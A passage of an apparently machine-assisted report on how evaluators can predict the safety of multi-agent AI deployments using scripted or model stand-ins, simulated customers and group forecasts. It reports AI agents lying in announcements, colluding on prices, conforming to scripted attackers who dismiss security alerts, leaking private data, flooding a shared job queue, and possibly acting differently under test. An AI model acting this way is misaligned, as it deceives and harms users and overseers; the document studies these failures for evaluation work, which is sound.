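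The researchers searched the rule-based runs for the 1% that came closest to the language-model runs in resources over time and in attacks. These runs reproduced the totals fairly well, but not how the language models' behaviour changed between prompt conditions. For example, letting the language-model agents announce their plans cut the share of runs in which the biosphere ran out from 40% to 7%, but it also cut the share of agents surviving from 65% to 35%. A rule with no announcements can't show either effect. Showing agents their neighbours' record of honesty also cut biosphere failures, from 13% to none. Even the match in totals is of limited use for prediction, because the researchers needed the language-model results to pick the matching rules.

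Lying is the clearest example of this omission. The rule-based agents announce nothing, so their lie rate is zero by construction. The language-model agents' announcements did not match their action on the next turn 44% of the time without permission to lie, and 65% of the time when the prompt allowed it. Some of these mismatches may be changes of mind, since the researchers compared only announcements and actions. Most were threats that the agent didn't carry out or attacks on a different target. Promising peace and then attacking made up only 0.4–2% of announcements, so the incident rate depends heavily on whether the evaluator counts false statements or betrayals.

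### Pricing: the rival decides the result

Researchers have studied collusion between sellers, a safety problem, using many kinds of rival. In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026) had two copies of an open reasoning model set prices repeatedly and told them to care about future profit. Their prices settled about 22% above the competitive level. The researchers then replaced one copy with a Q-learning program, which keeps a table of estimated profits for each price in each situation and updates it by trial and error. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026) notes that such programs often need long training. Keppo, Li and colleagues trained theirs against each other before pairing one with the language model. Prices were only 2% above the competitive level when the table was frozen, which makes the program a scripted agent, and 8% above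 it when the table kept updating.

The language model's written reasoning suggests why. The model held its price steady "to foster cooperation", but the program's price kept jumping, and the model eventually cut its own price to keep its customers. Keppo and colleagues warn that such text does not prove what caused the behaviour, though the prices themselves are clear. If both sellers in the real market will be language models, using a Q-learning program with a frozen table as a stand-in for one of them would understate the price rise by a factor of eleven. If the real rival will be a Q-learning program, using a second language model in its place would overstate the rise by the same factor if the program's table is frozen, but by a factor of less than three if the program is still learning.

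How common collusion looks depends on which script the evaluator writes. Some scripts make it look rarer, but the rule that followed a language model up to the highest price did not. Bichler and colleagues also ran seven standard learning algorithms against each other in every combination for ten million periods. Of the 21 pairings without an algorithm called UCB, 20 ended near the competitive price. Of the seven pairings with UCB, five did, and two copies of UCB kept prices close to the maximum.

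Even an evaluator who uses the right language model as the rival may get the wrong result if the model is given different market information from what the real rival would see. In the same market, sellers that read the full price history, including their rival's prices, and posted a new price every period could keep prices high. When sellers instead received summaries and chose a set of probabilities for different prices every 25 periods, prices drifted down towards the competitive price. The researchers then varied these features separately in a second market. Hiding the rival's prices and summarising the history lowered prices much more than changing the form of the answer. Results varied widely between runs, and there were only five runs per condition, so the sizes of the effects are uncertain.

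Some evidence from real markets suggests that results depend on the rival. *Who Leads and Who Collects* (2026) cites a finding that margins at German petrol stations rose after both competitors in a local pair adopted pricing software, but not when only one did. This finding concerns pricing software in general, so it doesn't confirm any of the percentages above.

A script can also imitate a language model using little compute, but someone has to observe the model first. Bichler and colleagues wrote a rule to imitate the language-model sellers that worked from summaries. The rule mostly repeats its recent prices, favours those that have recently earned money, and is less likely to move to higher ones. They fitted it on some runs and used it in place of the language model in 70 others. It missed the model's final price by 0.020 on average, while the alternatives missed by 0.033 to 0.074. The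 rule doesn't explain the behaviour of sellers that saw their rival's prices, so a new interface would need a new rule.

### When a script is the better instrument

Sometimes the evaluator wants to know how an agent responds to one particular thing, and a lifelike counterpart would interfere. Anthropic used scripts to test how well its models notice that a source is lying. In each run, a listener agent makes 10 to 15 decisions, such as which route to take, about a world it can't see. Four scripted scouts report on overlapping parts of that world, and one of them lies at a fixed rate about things relevant to the decision. Nobody tells the listener that a scout might be unreliable. Because the reports overlap, a false one will eventually contradict an honest one.

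Anthropic compared the listeners with two simple policies. One trusts everybody, and the other ignores the liar once two other scouts have contradicted it. Newer models came closer to the second policy. As the liar lied more often, Claude Mythos 5 kept choosing the right route about 85% of the time, while the Sonnet models, which are smaller, fell to about 62%.

A language model in the liar's role would have made these figures hard to interpret. It might refuse to lie, or lie more cleverly to one listener than to another, so a difference between two listeners could come from the liar's behavior. With a script, every listener faces the same rate of lying, and the researchers can raise that rate without changing anything else. The script also makes the second policy possible, because the researchers know exactly when the reports contain enough information to identify the liar. For a similar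 reason, researchers script a stubborn minority to see whether a group will follow it.

However, the accuracy figures do not predict how often a real informant would fool the same models. The test is too easy in one respect, because a fraudster might tell the truth for weeks and lie only once, when lying would benefit them, which gives the listener no earlier contradiction to learn from. It may also be too hard, because a listener in production could ask a scout how it knows something or check with a person.

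### Models playing customers

To simulate a person who will talk, hesitate and complain, most evaluators use a role-playing language model. For the τ-bench comparison in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues had 451 people and 31 models play the customer in the same 165 airline and retail tasks, all served by the same agent. The agent succeeded in 63.6% of tasks with people. It did better with most of the general-purpose models, reaching 77.8% with the best of them.

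The transcripts show that these simulated customers were so easy to serve because the agent rarely had to work out what they wanted or calm them down. Of the messages people wrote, 29% were short, compared with 1% of GPT-4o's. GPT-4o was polite in 49% of its messages, and people in 15%. A person might ask for help with a return and give the order number only when asked, while a model tends to give the name, email address, order number and date at once. When something goes wrong, people are more likely to accuse the agent, while models are more likely to suggest another approach.

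Language-model developers train their models to be helpful and to follow instructions, which probably explains much of this. It may also explain why stronger models were not reliably better at playing customers. Zhou and colleagues combined six measures of resemblance into an index from 0 to 100. One group of people scored 92.7 when compared with another, and the best model, DeepSeek-V3.1, scored 76.0. More capable models tended to score higher within OpenAI's GPT series, but general ability was a poor guide in other families. Although GPT-5.1 beat GPT-4o on the index, GPT-4o better predicted how often the agent would succeed with people on easier and harder tasks. General ability tests reward complete, clear answers, which realistic customers often don't give.

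Two remedies did not work well. The agent succeeded less often with four models that other researchers had trained to imitate users or human behaviour than it did with people, apparently because the models struggled to follow the task instructions. Zhou and colleagues also rewrote a prompt for GPT-5 mini to correct the habits they had found. On 50 tasks, some habits moved closer to people's, but the index fell from 70.9 to 64.6 and the average error in predicted success rose from 18 to 29 percentage points. They describe this as a small initial experiment, and a better prompt might still help.

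The best simulated customers still predicted outcomes fairly well. When the researchers grouped tasks by difficulty, GPT-4o's average error was about 10 percentage points, compared with about 8 when one group of people was used to predict another's results. So a model can write very differently from a real customer and still give a usable estimate of the success rate, at least on these tasks.

*Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) reported a less favourable result on a smaller set of retail tasks. The study recruited people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria for 18 tasks covering six levels of difficulty, and kept GPT-4o as the agent. The agent's average success rate was 45.2% with Americans and 50% with simulated users, but at each level of difficulty the simulated and human rates differed by 15 points on average. On the hardest tasks, the agent had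 never succeeded with simulated users but succeeded 31% of the time with Americans. On tasks where it had succeeded 60% of the time in simulation, its success rate with Americans was 39%.

The way the researchers sorted tasks explains part of the surprising result on the hardest ones. They put a task at the bottom level if it failed in all five simulated runs, then compared the results with real people against those same five runs. A task can fail five times by chance and succeed on the sixth, even if the customer is still simulated. The sorting doesn't readily explain the shortfall on the 60% tasks.

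The agent's success rate also depended on which model played the customer. On the full set of 115 retail tasks, it was 67.0% with Claude Sonnet 3.7 in that role and 75.9% with Sonnet 4.5. Someone comparing two agents could easily mistake a change of simulated customer for an improvement in the agent.

Simulation was also less accurate for some groups than for others. Among the Americans, the average simulation error was 11.7 points for white speakers of Standard American English and 20.3 points for Black speakers of African American Vernacular English. The agent itself succeeded 50.6% of the time with the white speakers and 39.4% with the Black speakers. Among those aged 55 and over, the success rates were 52.1% and 33.4%, although this age group included only 22 Black speakers. An insurer that relied on simulated customers to test its agent would therefore get less accurate results for the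 customers its agent most often failed.

Both studies measured completed tasks, not leaks or other safety incidents, so the error in an incident rate may be quite different in size, and its direction is unclear. A patient customer never pressures the claims agent into breaking a rule, which should lower the leak rate, but a customer who volunteers every detail gives the agent more to leak. The people in both studies were also playing a part, and a customer who has really lost money may be much angrier than a paid participant.

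### Matching totals without matching individuals

Even if the insurer's simulated customers match real ones on the average rate, the individuals may still be wrong. Ferraz de Arruda, Gracia Lázaro and colleagues (2026), in *Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents*, repeated a large experiment in which people played the prisoner's dilemma with their neighbours in a network. They put language models in the same networks with the same payoffs and told each one what its neighbours had done in the previous round. Nine open models cooperated at very different rates. The researchers continued with the one closest to people, a version of Llama 4, so its match with the human average is partly due to selection.

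In both groups, cooperation fell early and then levelled off. On a grid of 625 players, people cooperated in 36.8% of rounds on average and the models in 29.1%. But people differed from one another far more, with a standard deviation of 17.0 percentage points against 6.9 for the models. On a less regular network the standard deviations were much closer, at 15.8 and 14.8 points, so even a single model's uniformity can vary with the network.

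A narrow spread matters for safety because serious incidents may depend on a few extreme individuals. If the distributions on the grid were bell-shaped, which is only a rough approximation, about 36 of 625 people would cooperate less than a tenth of the time, compared with about two of 625 models, even though the models cooperated less on average. A test that used these models to study how a group copes with players who betray almost everyone would include hardly any such players.

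The models also followed different rules. People's willingness to cooperate rose roughly in a straight line with the share of neighbours who had just cooperated, and it also depended on their own last move. The models often responded more steeply. On the grid, after a betrayal, they even became less likely to cooperate as more of their neighbours cooperated. An evaluator who used these models to predict the effect of a policy that makes neighbours more cooperative could get the sign of the effect wrong, despite having matched the average.

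Ferraz de Arruda and colleagues tried to restore some variety by replacing 20% of the models with agents that chose at random. On the grid, this reduced the typical error in the predicted chance of cooperating after a cooperative move from 40 to 26 percentage points, which is still large. On the less regular network, it slightly worsened the match in how individuals differed. A baseline in which every agent cooperated with the same probability, set to the human average, matched the human spread on that network better than the language models did with or without the random agents. This baseline contains no model of cooperation and requires the human average in advance, but an evaluator who has that average should at least check that an expensive simulation outperforms it.

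### When the real counterpart is also a model

These studies all compare models with people, so their results don't transfer directly to a model that stands in for another agent. If the insurer's claims agent will deal with a garage's language-model agent, a polite simulated counterpart that supplies every detail at once may be realistic. Little variation between counterparts may be realistic too, if every garage uses the same agent. The studies therefore give no reason to expect the claims agent to do worse against the garage's real agent than against a simulated one.

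The same agent's success rate moved by nine points when only the model playing the customer changed, which is a reason to check whether the choice of model also matters when the counterpart is an agent. A model prompted to act like another company's agent also lacks that agent's real instructions, tools and memory, and the pricing experiments show how much an agent's behaviour can depend on the history it sees. None of the comparisons above includes both a role-playing model and the production agent it imitates, so the size of the resulting error is unknown. The stand-in may also behave differently if it recognises the scenario as a test.

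### A rule for choosing

The choice of stand-in should depend on who or what the counterpart will be in production. If the counterpart will be a language-model agent that the evaluator can run, the best stand-in is that agent itself, with the same model version, prompt, memory and view of past events. Having another model impersonate it might save money but has no other advantage. If the counterpart will be a fixed program, the evaluator should use that program.

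Role-playing models should stand in for customers, outsiders and other companies' agents, which the evaluator can't simply copy. The evaluator should use models from several families, since one may have habits that the others lack. Even if the models agree, real conversations are still needed. Zhou and colleagues recommend comparing agents broadly in simulation and then having people repeat a smaller set of easy and hard tasks. The evaluator should compare the stand-ins with people on the spread of individual behaviour as well as the average, and check that both react to a change in conditions in the same way.

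A script is the right choice when the evaluator wants to predict how an agent will respond to behavior that a rule can fully describe, such as lying in every fifth report. The evaluator should then vary the rule over a plausible range and report the result as the agent's response to that rule, not as an estimate of how often incidents will happen in production.

Before trusting any of these stand-ins, the insurer can run the same claims with a different one. If the leak rate is 2% with a scripted garage and 12% with one played by a language model, the claims agent's safety depends on how the garage behaves, and the insurer needs records of real garages before it can predict a rate.

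## Predicting a group from tests of single agents

Even if a stand-in behaves almost exactly like the insurer's production agent when tested alone, the insurer's prediction for a team of ten can be badly wrong. The team makes many more decisions than a single agent, and each decision changes what the other agents read before making their own.

### Many small chances to diverge

Let e be the most that the two agents' probabilities for any choice or set of choices can differ in a single decision, given the same instructions and history. If e is 0.002, those probabilities differ by at most 0.2 percentage points. We can then link the agents' random draws so that they make the same choice with probability at least 1 − e, a standard fact set out in *Exploration and Experimentation with a Misspecified Simulator* (2026).

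Now imagine the simulated team and the real team working side by side on identical claims with identical software. As long as every choice so far has matched, both teams have the same history, so the next choice also matches with probability at least 1 − e. If N agents make T decisions each, the two runs match from start to finish with probability at least (1 − e)^(NT). Only runs that diverge somewhere can end differently, so the probability of any outcome can differ between simulation and reality by at most

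1 − (1 − e)^(NT)

With e = 0.002, ten agents and 50 decisions each, this limit is about 63 percentage points.

Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, prove a limit of this kind for one agent in an imperfect model of its world. Older proofs added up the errors, which here would give a limit of 100 percentage points after 500 decisions and an impossible 200 after 1,000. Multiplying the chances of agreement instead gives 63 and 86. Lobel and Parr also construct a case that reaches their limit exactly. The insurer's equivalent would be a stand-in that never leaks and a production agent with a 1-in-500 chance of leaking at each decision. If the insurer counts shifts with at least one leak, the simulated rate is 0% and the real rate is 63%.

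This is a worst case, though, because it assumes that every deviation pushes in the same direction and that a single one settles the outcome. If the insurer instead measured the share of decisions that leak, the same two agents would differ by only 0.2 points, however long they worked. In practice, many deviations are harmless changes of wording, some cancel out, and a checking agent may catch others.

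The limit isn't much use as a guarantee either. Keeping it below 5 points over 500 decisions requires an e of no more than about 0.0001. By the 3/n rule, it takes about 30,000 clean runs to rule out even one behaviour at that rate. e also has to stay that low for every history the team might produce, including long exchanges between agents, which don't occur when an agent is tested alone.

### Errors that feed on themselves

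When agents see one another's decisions, a small error can change the team's approval rate. Let m be the share of doubtful claims that a team approves, and let F(m) be the rate at which one agent approves them after seeing its colleagues approve at rate m. The team's approval rate settles where m = F(m).

Suppose production agents follow F(m) = 0.02 + 0.9m. An agent with no approving colleagues approves 2% of doubtful claims, but a team settles at 0.02 / (1 − 0.9) = 20%. If the stand-in approves 3% alone and responds to colleagues in the same way, its team settles at 30%, so a one-point error for a single agent becomes a ten-point error for the team.

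More generally, suppose that the stand-in's response is too high by a small amount ε. Its team settles at a level m̂ where m̂ = F(m̂) + ε. Subtract m = F(m), and replace F(m̂) − F(m) with the slope F′ times the distance between the two levels:

m̂ − m ≈ ε / (1 − F′)

The original error adds ε, the colleagues' reaction to it adds F′ε, their reaction to that adds F′²ε, and so on. A slope F′ of 0.5 doubles the error, and a slope of 0.9 multiplies it by ten. If agents become stricter when their colleagues are lenient, the slope is negative and the error shrinks.

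Errors in the slope are harder to find. A stand-in that also approves 2% alone but has a slope of 0.8 would settle at 10%, half the real figure, and testing it without colleagues could not reveal that it differs from the production agent.

Baumann and Starnini (2026), in *Predictability of Collective Behavior in Networks of LLM Agents*, derive the same multiplier for posts that spread through a network of agents and check the approximation against simulations. Where the predicted and actual spread were similar, the approximation was usually within 20% of the true error, though it overestimated the largest error by about a third. It failed where one version of the agents spread a post to most of the network and the other did not. The formula divides by zero when the slope reaches 1, so near that point an evaluator can use it to recognize that a prediction is fragile, but not to estimate how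 large the error will be.

### Incidents that cause incidents

A similar calculation applies when one leak prompts others. Let R be the average number of further leaks that each leak directly causes. On average, one initial leak causes R more, those cause R² more, and the whole chain contains 1 + R + R² + … = 1 / (1 − R) leaks if R is below 1. Epidemiologists use this formula for infections that pass between people too rarely to sustain themselves, as *Evolution and emergence of novel human infections* explains.

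If R is 0.2 and the simulated value is 0.1, the predicted average is 1.1 leaks per chain and the real average is 1.25. If R is 0.9 and the simulated value is 0.8, the predicted average is 5 leaks and the real average is 10. If R is 1 or more, the sum is infinite, and a real chain would stop by chance or when it ran out of agents.

Averages can also hide the chains that matter most. *Benchmarking Emergent Coordination in Large-Scale LLM Populations* (2026) identifies 10,323 cascades, almost all involving text or memes, on Moltbook, a social network whose users are AI agents. Cascade sizes follow a power law with an exponent of 2.57. Under that distribution, about one cascade in 1,400 is at least 100 times the minimum size, so a test with a hundred chains would probably include none that large. Leaks may not spread as memes do, but an evaluator should look at the largest chains as well as the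 mean.

### Twelve agents and one alert

*Aligned Alone, Misaligned Together* (Magistrali and Shani, 2026) tested whether an evaluator can predict the result of an attack by measuring this kind of feedback beforehand. The agents were copies of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open model, playing security analysts. Each group of 12 repeatedly considered the same alert about a data transfer to an outside company, and an agent could either escalate the alert for human review or dismiss it as harmless.

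Each round, the researchers drew 12 random pairs of agents. Paired agents chose without seeing each other's choice, then each stored both choices and its partner's job title in a memory that held only its last five meetings. Under the scoring rule in the prompt, an agent gained 100 points for matching its partner and lost 50 for differing. After 15 rounds without attackers, the researchers replaced some agents with scripted attackers that always dismissed the alert. In the main tests, the attackers also gave a fixed, expert-sounding reason.

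The researchers wrote six versions of the alert, with increasingly good evidence that the transfer was innocent. Two in the middle differed only in one unimportant log line, which was missing in one version and had arrived late in the other. A lone agent dismissed the version with the missing line 38.8% of the time and the version with the late line 34.5% of the time, a difference of 4.3 points, even though the second version had better evidence of innocence. Honest groups, whose members could not read each other's reasons, dismissed the same two versions about 26% and 54% of the time, a difference of 28 points in the opposite direction.

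The lone-agent figures average over both orders in which the prompt can list the two options. The lone agent's answers were 8.5 points apart with escalation listed first and practically equal with dismissal first. All the group runs listed escalation first and used a lower temperature, which makes a model's preferred answer more likely. Converting the lone-agent figures to those settings with the paper's formula gives about 36% and 25%, so the mismatch with the groups was, if anything, larger than in the headline numbers.

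Here, the interacting groups' ordering fitted the evidence better than the lone agent's did, and neither choice broke a rule. For the clearest alerts at both ends of the scale, the groups settled close to what a lone agent preferred.

### A forecast from ordinary logs

To predict what attackers would do to a group, Magistrali and Shani used 12 logs, all from before any attack. They sorted the agents' decisions by how many dismissals the agent remembered, from none to five, and the average dismissal rate for each number gave them a response curve. Agents that remembered no dismissals dismissed the alert with the missing line 21% of the time. The rate rose to 22%, 27%, 35%, 49% and 66% for agents that remembered one to five dismissals, respectively. The 66% figure is uncertain because it is based on 11 decisions.

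The forecast then needs a level that reproduces itself. If honest agents dismiss at rate m and k of the 12 agents are attackers, a remembered partner will have dismissed with probability

φ = ((12 − k)m + k) / 12

Treating the five memories as independent gives the probability of remembering each number of dismissals. Weighting the response curve g(d) by these probabilities gives the rate at which honest agents would dismiss:

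F(m) = Σ_d C(5, d) φ^d (1 − φ)^(5−d) g(d)

Here d is the number of remembered dismissals, and C(5, d) is the number of ways to arrange them among five memories. The forecast is the value of m for which F(m) = m.

Magistrali and Shani made their main forecasts for the alert with the complete log, and recorded them before running the attacks:

| Attackers among 12 agents | Forecast dismissal rate of honest agents | Measured rate | Error |
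|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 59.9% | 60.6% | 0.8 points |
| 4 | 65.4% | 65.8% | 0.4 points |
| 5 | 68.0% | 68.5% | 0.5 points |

The study counted a forecast as successful if it came within 5 points, a threshold so loose that a constant guess of 65% would have passed all three tests, with an average error of 2.9 points. The forecasts also beat estimates interpolated from groups the researchers had already attacked, which is more impressive because those estimates had average errors of only 1.6 to 2.1 points. However, the researchers had seen those earlier attacks when they chose the type of model, and they ran each condition only four times.

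Some of the accuracy was also luck, because two errors mostly cancelled out. Under attack, agents dismissed more often than the curve predicted for the same number of remembered dismissals, but their memories contained fewer dismissals than the independence assumption implied. With two attackers, these errors would have moved the forecast by 2.8 and 2.1 points in opposite directions. In later tests with up to 48 agents, the forecasts were always too high. They stayed within 3.3 points of the measured rates, but in 8 of 12 conditions the measured rate fell below the forecast's 95% range.

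### The same forecast from a lone agent

Magistrali and Shani also built a forecast from tests of one agent. They gave the agent made-up histories that varied the number and order of its partners' dismissals and its own past choices, then used its answers to simulate a group of 12. For the alert with the complete log, this forecast was 18 points too high even with no attackers present. For the same alert, the forecast from group logs was 53.7%, compared with an average of 52.8% in new honest groups.

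Feedback explains part of an error that large. Without attackers, the fitted group response had a slope of 0.47, which multiplies errors by about 1.9. A mistake of roughly 10 points in the individual response could therefore produce the whole group error. With six attackers the slope fell to 0.31, because attackers don't react to anyone. The steepest part of the response curve limits the slope to at most 0.904, and an evaluator who knew only that limit would have to allow for errors growing tenfold.

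The lone agent did much better when the answer was clear. In another scenario, company policy forbade dismissing any alert with a required record missing, and a lone agent broke this rule less than 0.2% of the time. With six silent attackers in the group, honest agents broke it 1.1% of the time, close to what the lone agent's responses predicted. When the attackers argued for dismissal, the rate was 4.9%, and the forecast from group logs was off by 3.9 points. The forecast still passed the 5-point test, even though the measured rate was about five times the forecast. The response curve is based only on the number of dismissals, so it can't account for the arguments that come with them.

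All of these group results come from one small model. The researchers also tried models from the Qwen, Phi and Gemma families, but these almost always gave the same answer to a given alert, so there was no gradual response to measure. The agents had no tools, made no plans, and were told in their prompt that they would be rewarded for agreeing.

*Everyone Conforms, No One Believes* (2026) suggests that this last limit matters less than it might seem. It describes agents that joined a group conversation while privately disagreeing with the group. Removing the statement that others seemed supportive lowered conformity by only 3.2 points on average across eight models. Three of the models went along with the group more than 83% of the time even without that statement or the instruction to fit in.

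The borderline alert is a more serious limit. In *LLMs Trust Their Own* (2026), models conformed most on the tasks they found hardest, and models that could solve at least 70% of the tasks alone conformed only 10.4% of the time. A gap as large as 28 points is therefore most likely where an agent has no firm view. An insurer could use single-agent tests to find the claims on which agents have no firm view, and run its more expensive group tests on those.

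### What a test of one agent has to contain

Baumann and Starnini did successfully predict group behavior from a single agent. They ran networks of 1,000 copies of Mistral 7B, another small open model. Each agent was told how many of the accounts it followed had shared a political post, and decided whether to share it too. To predict the results, they asked a single agent the same question 200 times for each post and each combination of the number of accounts followed and the number that had shared the post.

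The number of accounts that had shared a post mattered as well as the fraction. When 2 of 10 accounts had shared it, the agent shared it at most 1% of the time. When 20 of 100 had, the agent shared it between 20% and 94% of the time, depending on the post. Predictions that accounted for both number and fraction closely matched the full simulations. In networks with a few very well-connected agents, predictions that averaged the response over agents with few and many contacts missed the final reach by 17 to 38 points on average. Averaged predictions usually overstated the spread, but for one post on a sparse network they missed a large cascade entirely.

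The prediction worked because of the experiment's design, as Baumann and Starnini acknowledge. Their agents had no memory and saw only the post and two numbers, so an agent tested alone was asked the same question as an agent in the network. Magistrali and Shani's agents had memories shaped by earlier meetings, which are much harder to reproduce when testing an agent alone.

With newer models, a test of one agent can even rank groups backwards. Yang (2026), in *When Is Emergent Consensus Real?*, gave five frontier models another agent's opinion on a scale from 0 to 100 and measured how far they moved towards it. Claude Opus 4.8 moved by 0.15 points for each point of change in the other opinion, and DeepSeek V4 Pro by 0.43. After six-agent written discussions, however, the Claude and GPT-5.5 groups had average spreads of only 3.0 and 4.6 points, while the DeepSeek, Gemini and Qwen groups remained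 59 to 76 points apart, even though the single-agent test would suggest that DeepSeek groups agree most easily.

Yang then measured how an agent responded to written arguments from a whole group. For all five models, this measure separated the groups that converged from those that stayed divided. Across 16 models, a stronger response correlated with a smaller final spread (−0.70). Testing a lone agent can therefore help predict a group's behavior if the tester shows it messages in the form it will meet in production, and from a whole group rather than one other agent.

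### Groups with more than one resting place

Even a perfectly measured response curve may not determine a single outcome. If the curve's slope exceeds 1 somewhere in the middle, a group can have two stable levels, and which one it reaches depends on its starting point or early chance events.

De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026), in *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, found such cases among nine models and 100 pairs of opposing opinions. They told each agent every other agent's current opinion and asked which opinion it supported. On one question about gender, 50 copies of Gemma 3 27B always settled on the same side when they started evenly divided. When nearly all of them started on the other side, they stayed there. Adding 35 agents that always supported that other side also moved the group to it, and the group stayed there after the researchers removed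 those agents. On energy policy, 225 such agents shifted the group only while they were present.

Magistrali and Shani's groups usually drifted back towards their earlier dismissal rate once the attackers left, as expected with a slope below 1. An evaluator can therefore use the measured slope, but not a lone agent's stated preference, to judge whether a temporary attack is likely to leave lasting damage.

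Early luck also affects what a group chooses. In *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (Hashemi, Ji and colleagues, 2026), agents from 13 models chose titles from a list of 48 new songs, read the lyrics and recommended the ones they liked. Two groups of 720 copies of the same model produced almost the same popularity shares when agents could not see earlier recommendations. But when agents could see the running totals, parallel groups of the same model made different songs popular. When the songs were listed by popularity, the first 30 agents' choices predicted later success better than the songs' appeal to independent agents did. This was true of every model, though more capable models herded less.

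The independent runs therefore gave a stable estimate of each song's appeal but did not reliably predict which songs would win in any particular group. If the insurer's agents can see how colleagues decided similar claims, the insurer should report the range of results across its simulated teams as well as the average.

### Privacy alone and in company

A study of privacy leaks shows how much a comparison between agents alone and agents in groups depends on which figures are compared. In *Got a Secret?* (listed by the conference as *Does Safety Molt?*), Priyanshu, Vijay and Pahwa (2026) built an imitation of Moltbook and gave each agent a fictional human owner with a profile of private facts. They report that privacy violations by OpenAI models rose from 19.95% in single exchanges to 45.3% in a social setting.

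These percentages come from different tests. The first is from CIMemories, an existing benchmark in which a model answers single requests. For the second, Priyanshu and colleagues put one live agent into a frozen copy of their social network, where no other agent could answer it, and let it read and post for up to 50 tool calls. In four out of five runs, they also planted popular posts in which invented agents discussed their owners' private details. The increase may come from the social setting, the longer task, the planted posts or the different scoring.

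The study also included a live version, in which 2,533 agents using three GPT-5 models wrote 111,209 posts and replies over 25 simulated days. About 2% of these leaked something. Comparing the benchmark with this figure instead would suggest that the presence of other agents cut the leak rate to a tenth. Neither comparison isolates the effect of other agents, which would require testing the same models, profiles and tasks, with the same judge, both with and without other live agents.

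The live version does contain better evidence that leaks encourage leaks. Replies leaked private information 12.8% of the time after a leaking reply and 1.6% of the time after a clean one. Some of this eightfold difference probably reflects the topic. Over 16% of the content in a community for introductions contained leaks, compared with under 2% in some technical communities, so a leaking reply is often a sign that the thread is on a topic where personal details tend to come up.

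Even if copying explained the entire difference, it would have added little to the overall leak rate. The feedback equation, m = 0.016 + 0.112m, gives a leak rate (m) of 1.8%, compared with 1.6% if nobody copied. The effect is small because agents rarely had a leak to copy. If an attacker made half of all replies leak, the same figures would give a rate of 7.2% for the replies that followed. These calculations include only copying from the reply directly above, although agents could read whole threads.

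An instruction to protect private information reduced leaks far more for some models than for others. In the frozen network, it cut the number of leaking messages from 2,296 to 482 for GPT-5, but only from 2,624 to 2,102 for GPT-4o. The two models look similar without the instruction, so an evaluator who left it out of the simulation would miss most of the difference between them in production. Another language model identified the leaks, and Priyanshu and colleagues advise treating the rates as upper bounds.

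### When every agent makes the same mistake

Agents can also fail together without influencing one another. Anthropic started 30 copies of a model at the same time and asked them to build a game. Eighteen of them gave their code branch the same name, "mvp-game-loop". In a writing workshop with no set subject, several agents in several runs called their first story "The Cartographer's Last Commission". When Anthropic asked a group to make something impressive, over half of the agents built either a compiler or a ray tracer, and those with similar projects ran into similar problems.

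Such similarity shrinks the effective sample and also changes the kind of incident an evaluator should expect. Suppose each of ten agents has a 2% chance of approving a new kind of forged invoice. If their decisions are independent, the chance that at least one approves it is 18%, and the chance that all ten do is practically zero. If they always decide alike, both chances are 2%. The expected number of approvals is the same, but with identical agents the insurer will have fewer incidents, each involving all ten agents. Using a second copy of the agent to check the first also adds no protection.

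Testing one agent can produce the 2% figure but can't show which of these patterns will occur. Replacing nine of the ten agents with varied role-playing models could hide the risk of a joint failure, while running ten copies from the same blank start could exaggerate it. Anthropic cautions that deployed agents will behave in more varied ways than its test agents did, because they will have different backgrounds and won't all be Claude models. It still expects agents facing the same situation to behave much more alike than people would.

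In one of Anthropic's examples, agents shared a computer system with limited capacity and had no other way to coordinate. They wrote programs that checked for a free place 30 times a second. In one run they submitted 2.4 million job requests, and the system accepted 117. One agent checking that often would have been a minor nuisance, so an evaluator who tested it alone would have had little reason to stop it.

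## Matching the deployed set-up: delegation, tools and memory

The agents that sent 2.4 million job requests could only do so because they had permission to start background programs and shared a queue with limited capacity. With narrower permissions or a bigger queue, the same model would have done little harm. An evaluator is therefore testing a whole configuration, which includes the model version, the system prompts (standing instructions given to a model before any task), how agents delegate work, the tools and their faults, the permissions, the memory, the length of the run and the data the agents read. Few tests match production on every item, so it helps to know which mismatches change the results most.

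### Losing the question on the way

Companies deploy models inside scaffolds, but most safety benchmarks test the model without one. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) measured the effect of this difference by giving six models 2,617 test items in each of four configurations, for a total of 62,808 scored answers. The items tested for social bias, agreeing with whatever opinion the user holds, believing common misconceptions, and refusing the wrong requests. Gringras publicly registered the hypotheses and analysis before collecting the data.

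The simplest configuration sent each question straight to the model. A scaffold called ReAct had the model reason in up to five rounds before answering. Another had a second copy of the model criticise the draft answer, and this criticism could trigger up to two revisions. The last, map-reduce, delegated the work: one call split the task into parts, worker calls handled the parts, and a final call combined their results.

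Bare models answered safely 72.8% of the time. ReAct lowered this by 0.7 percentage points and the critic by 0.6, both within the two-point margin that Gringras had set in advance as too small to matter. Map-reduce lowered it by 7.3 points, or about one more unsafe answer for every 14 questions. The loss came from the questions about bias and misconceptions, and was largest on misconceptions, where the score fell from 83.1% to 63.6%.

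To find the cause, Gringras traced 1,285 calls through the scaffolds. Most of the items were multiple-choice questions. The step that split up the task passed the safety instructions to every worker call, but passed the answer options to at most 4% of them. Nearly all the workers therefore answered without seeing the options, and the final call still had to pick a letter. A worker might correctly conclude that a passage doesn't reveal which of two people is bad with computers, without knowing that "can't tell" was one of the choices. DeepSeek V3.2's rate of biased answers rose from 2.5% to 29.5% this way.

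When Gringras passed the options on to the workers, the four models with a large drop recovered between 40% (GPT-5.2) and 89% (Claude Opus 4.6) of the loss. Much of the 7.3 points therefore comes from a fault in the test, and an insurer whose agents never answer multiple-choice questions shouldn't expect to see that part. Some of the loss still looks real, because GPT-5.2 answered 82.2% of a sample of these questions safely on its own but only 73.5% under map-reduce with the options restored. In a smaller experiment, Gringras found that delegation had practically no effect once the answer format was the same in both conditions. That experiment used as few as 60 questions per test, so it could easily have missed a nine-point loss in a single model.

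The effect also differed greatly between models, which the average doesn't show. Map-reduce lowered Opus 4.6's overall score by 15.6 points and raised Llama 4 Maverick's by 0.9. On the questions about agreeing with the user, it lowered Opus's score by 16.8 points and raised Llama's by 18.8.

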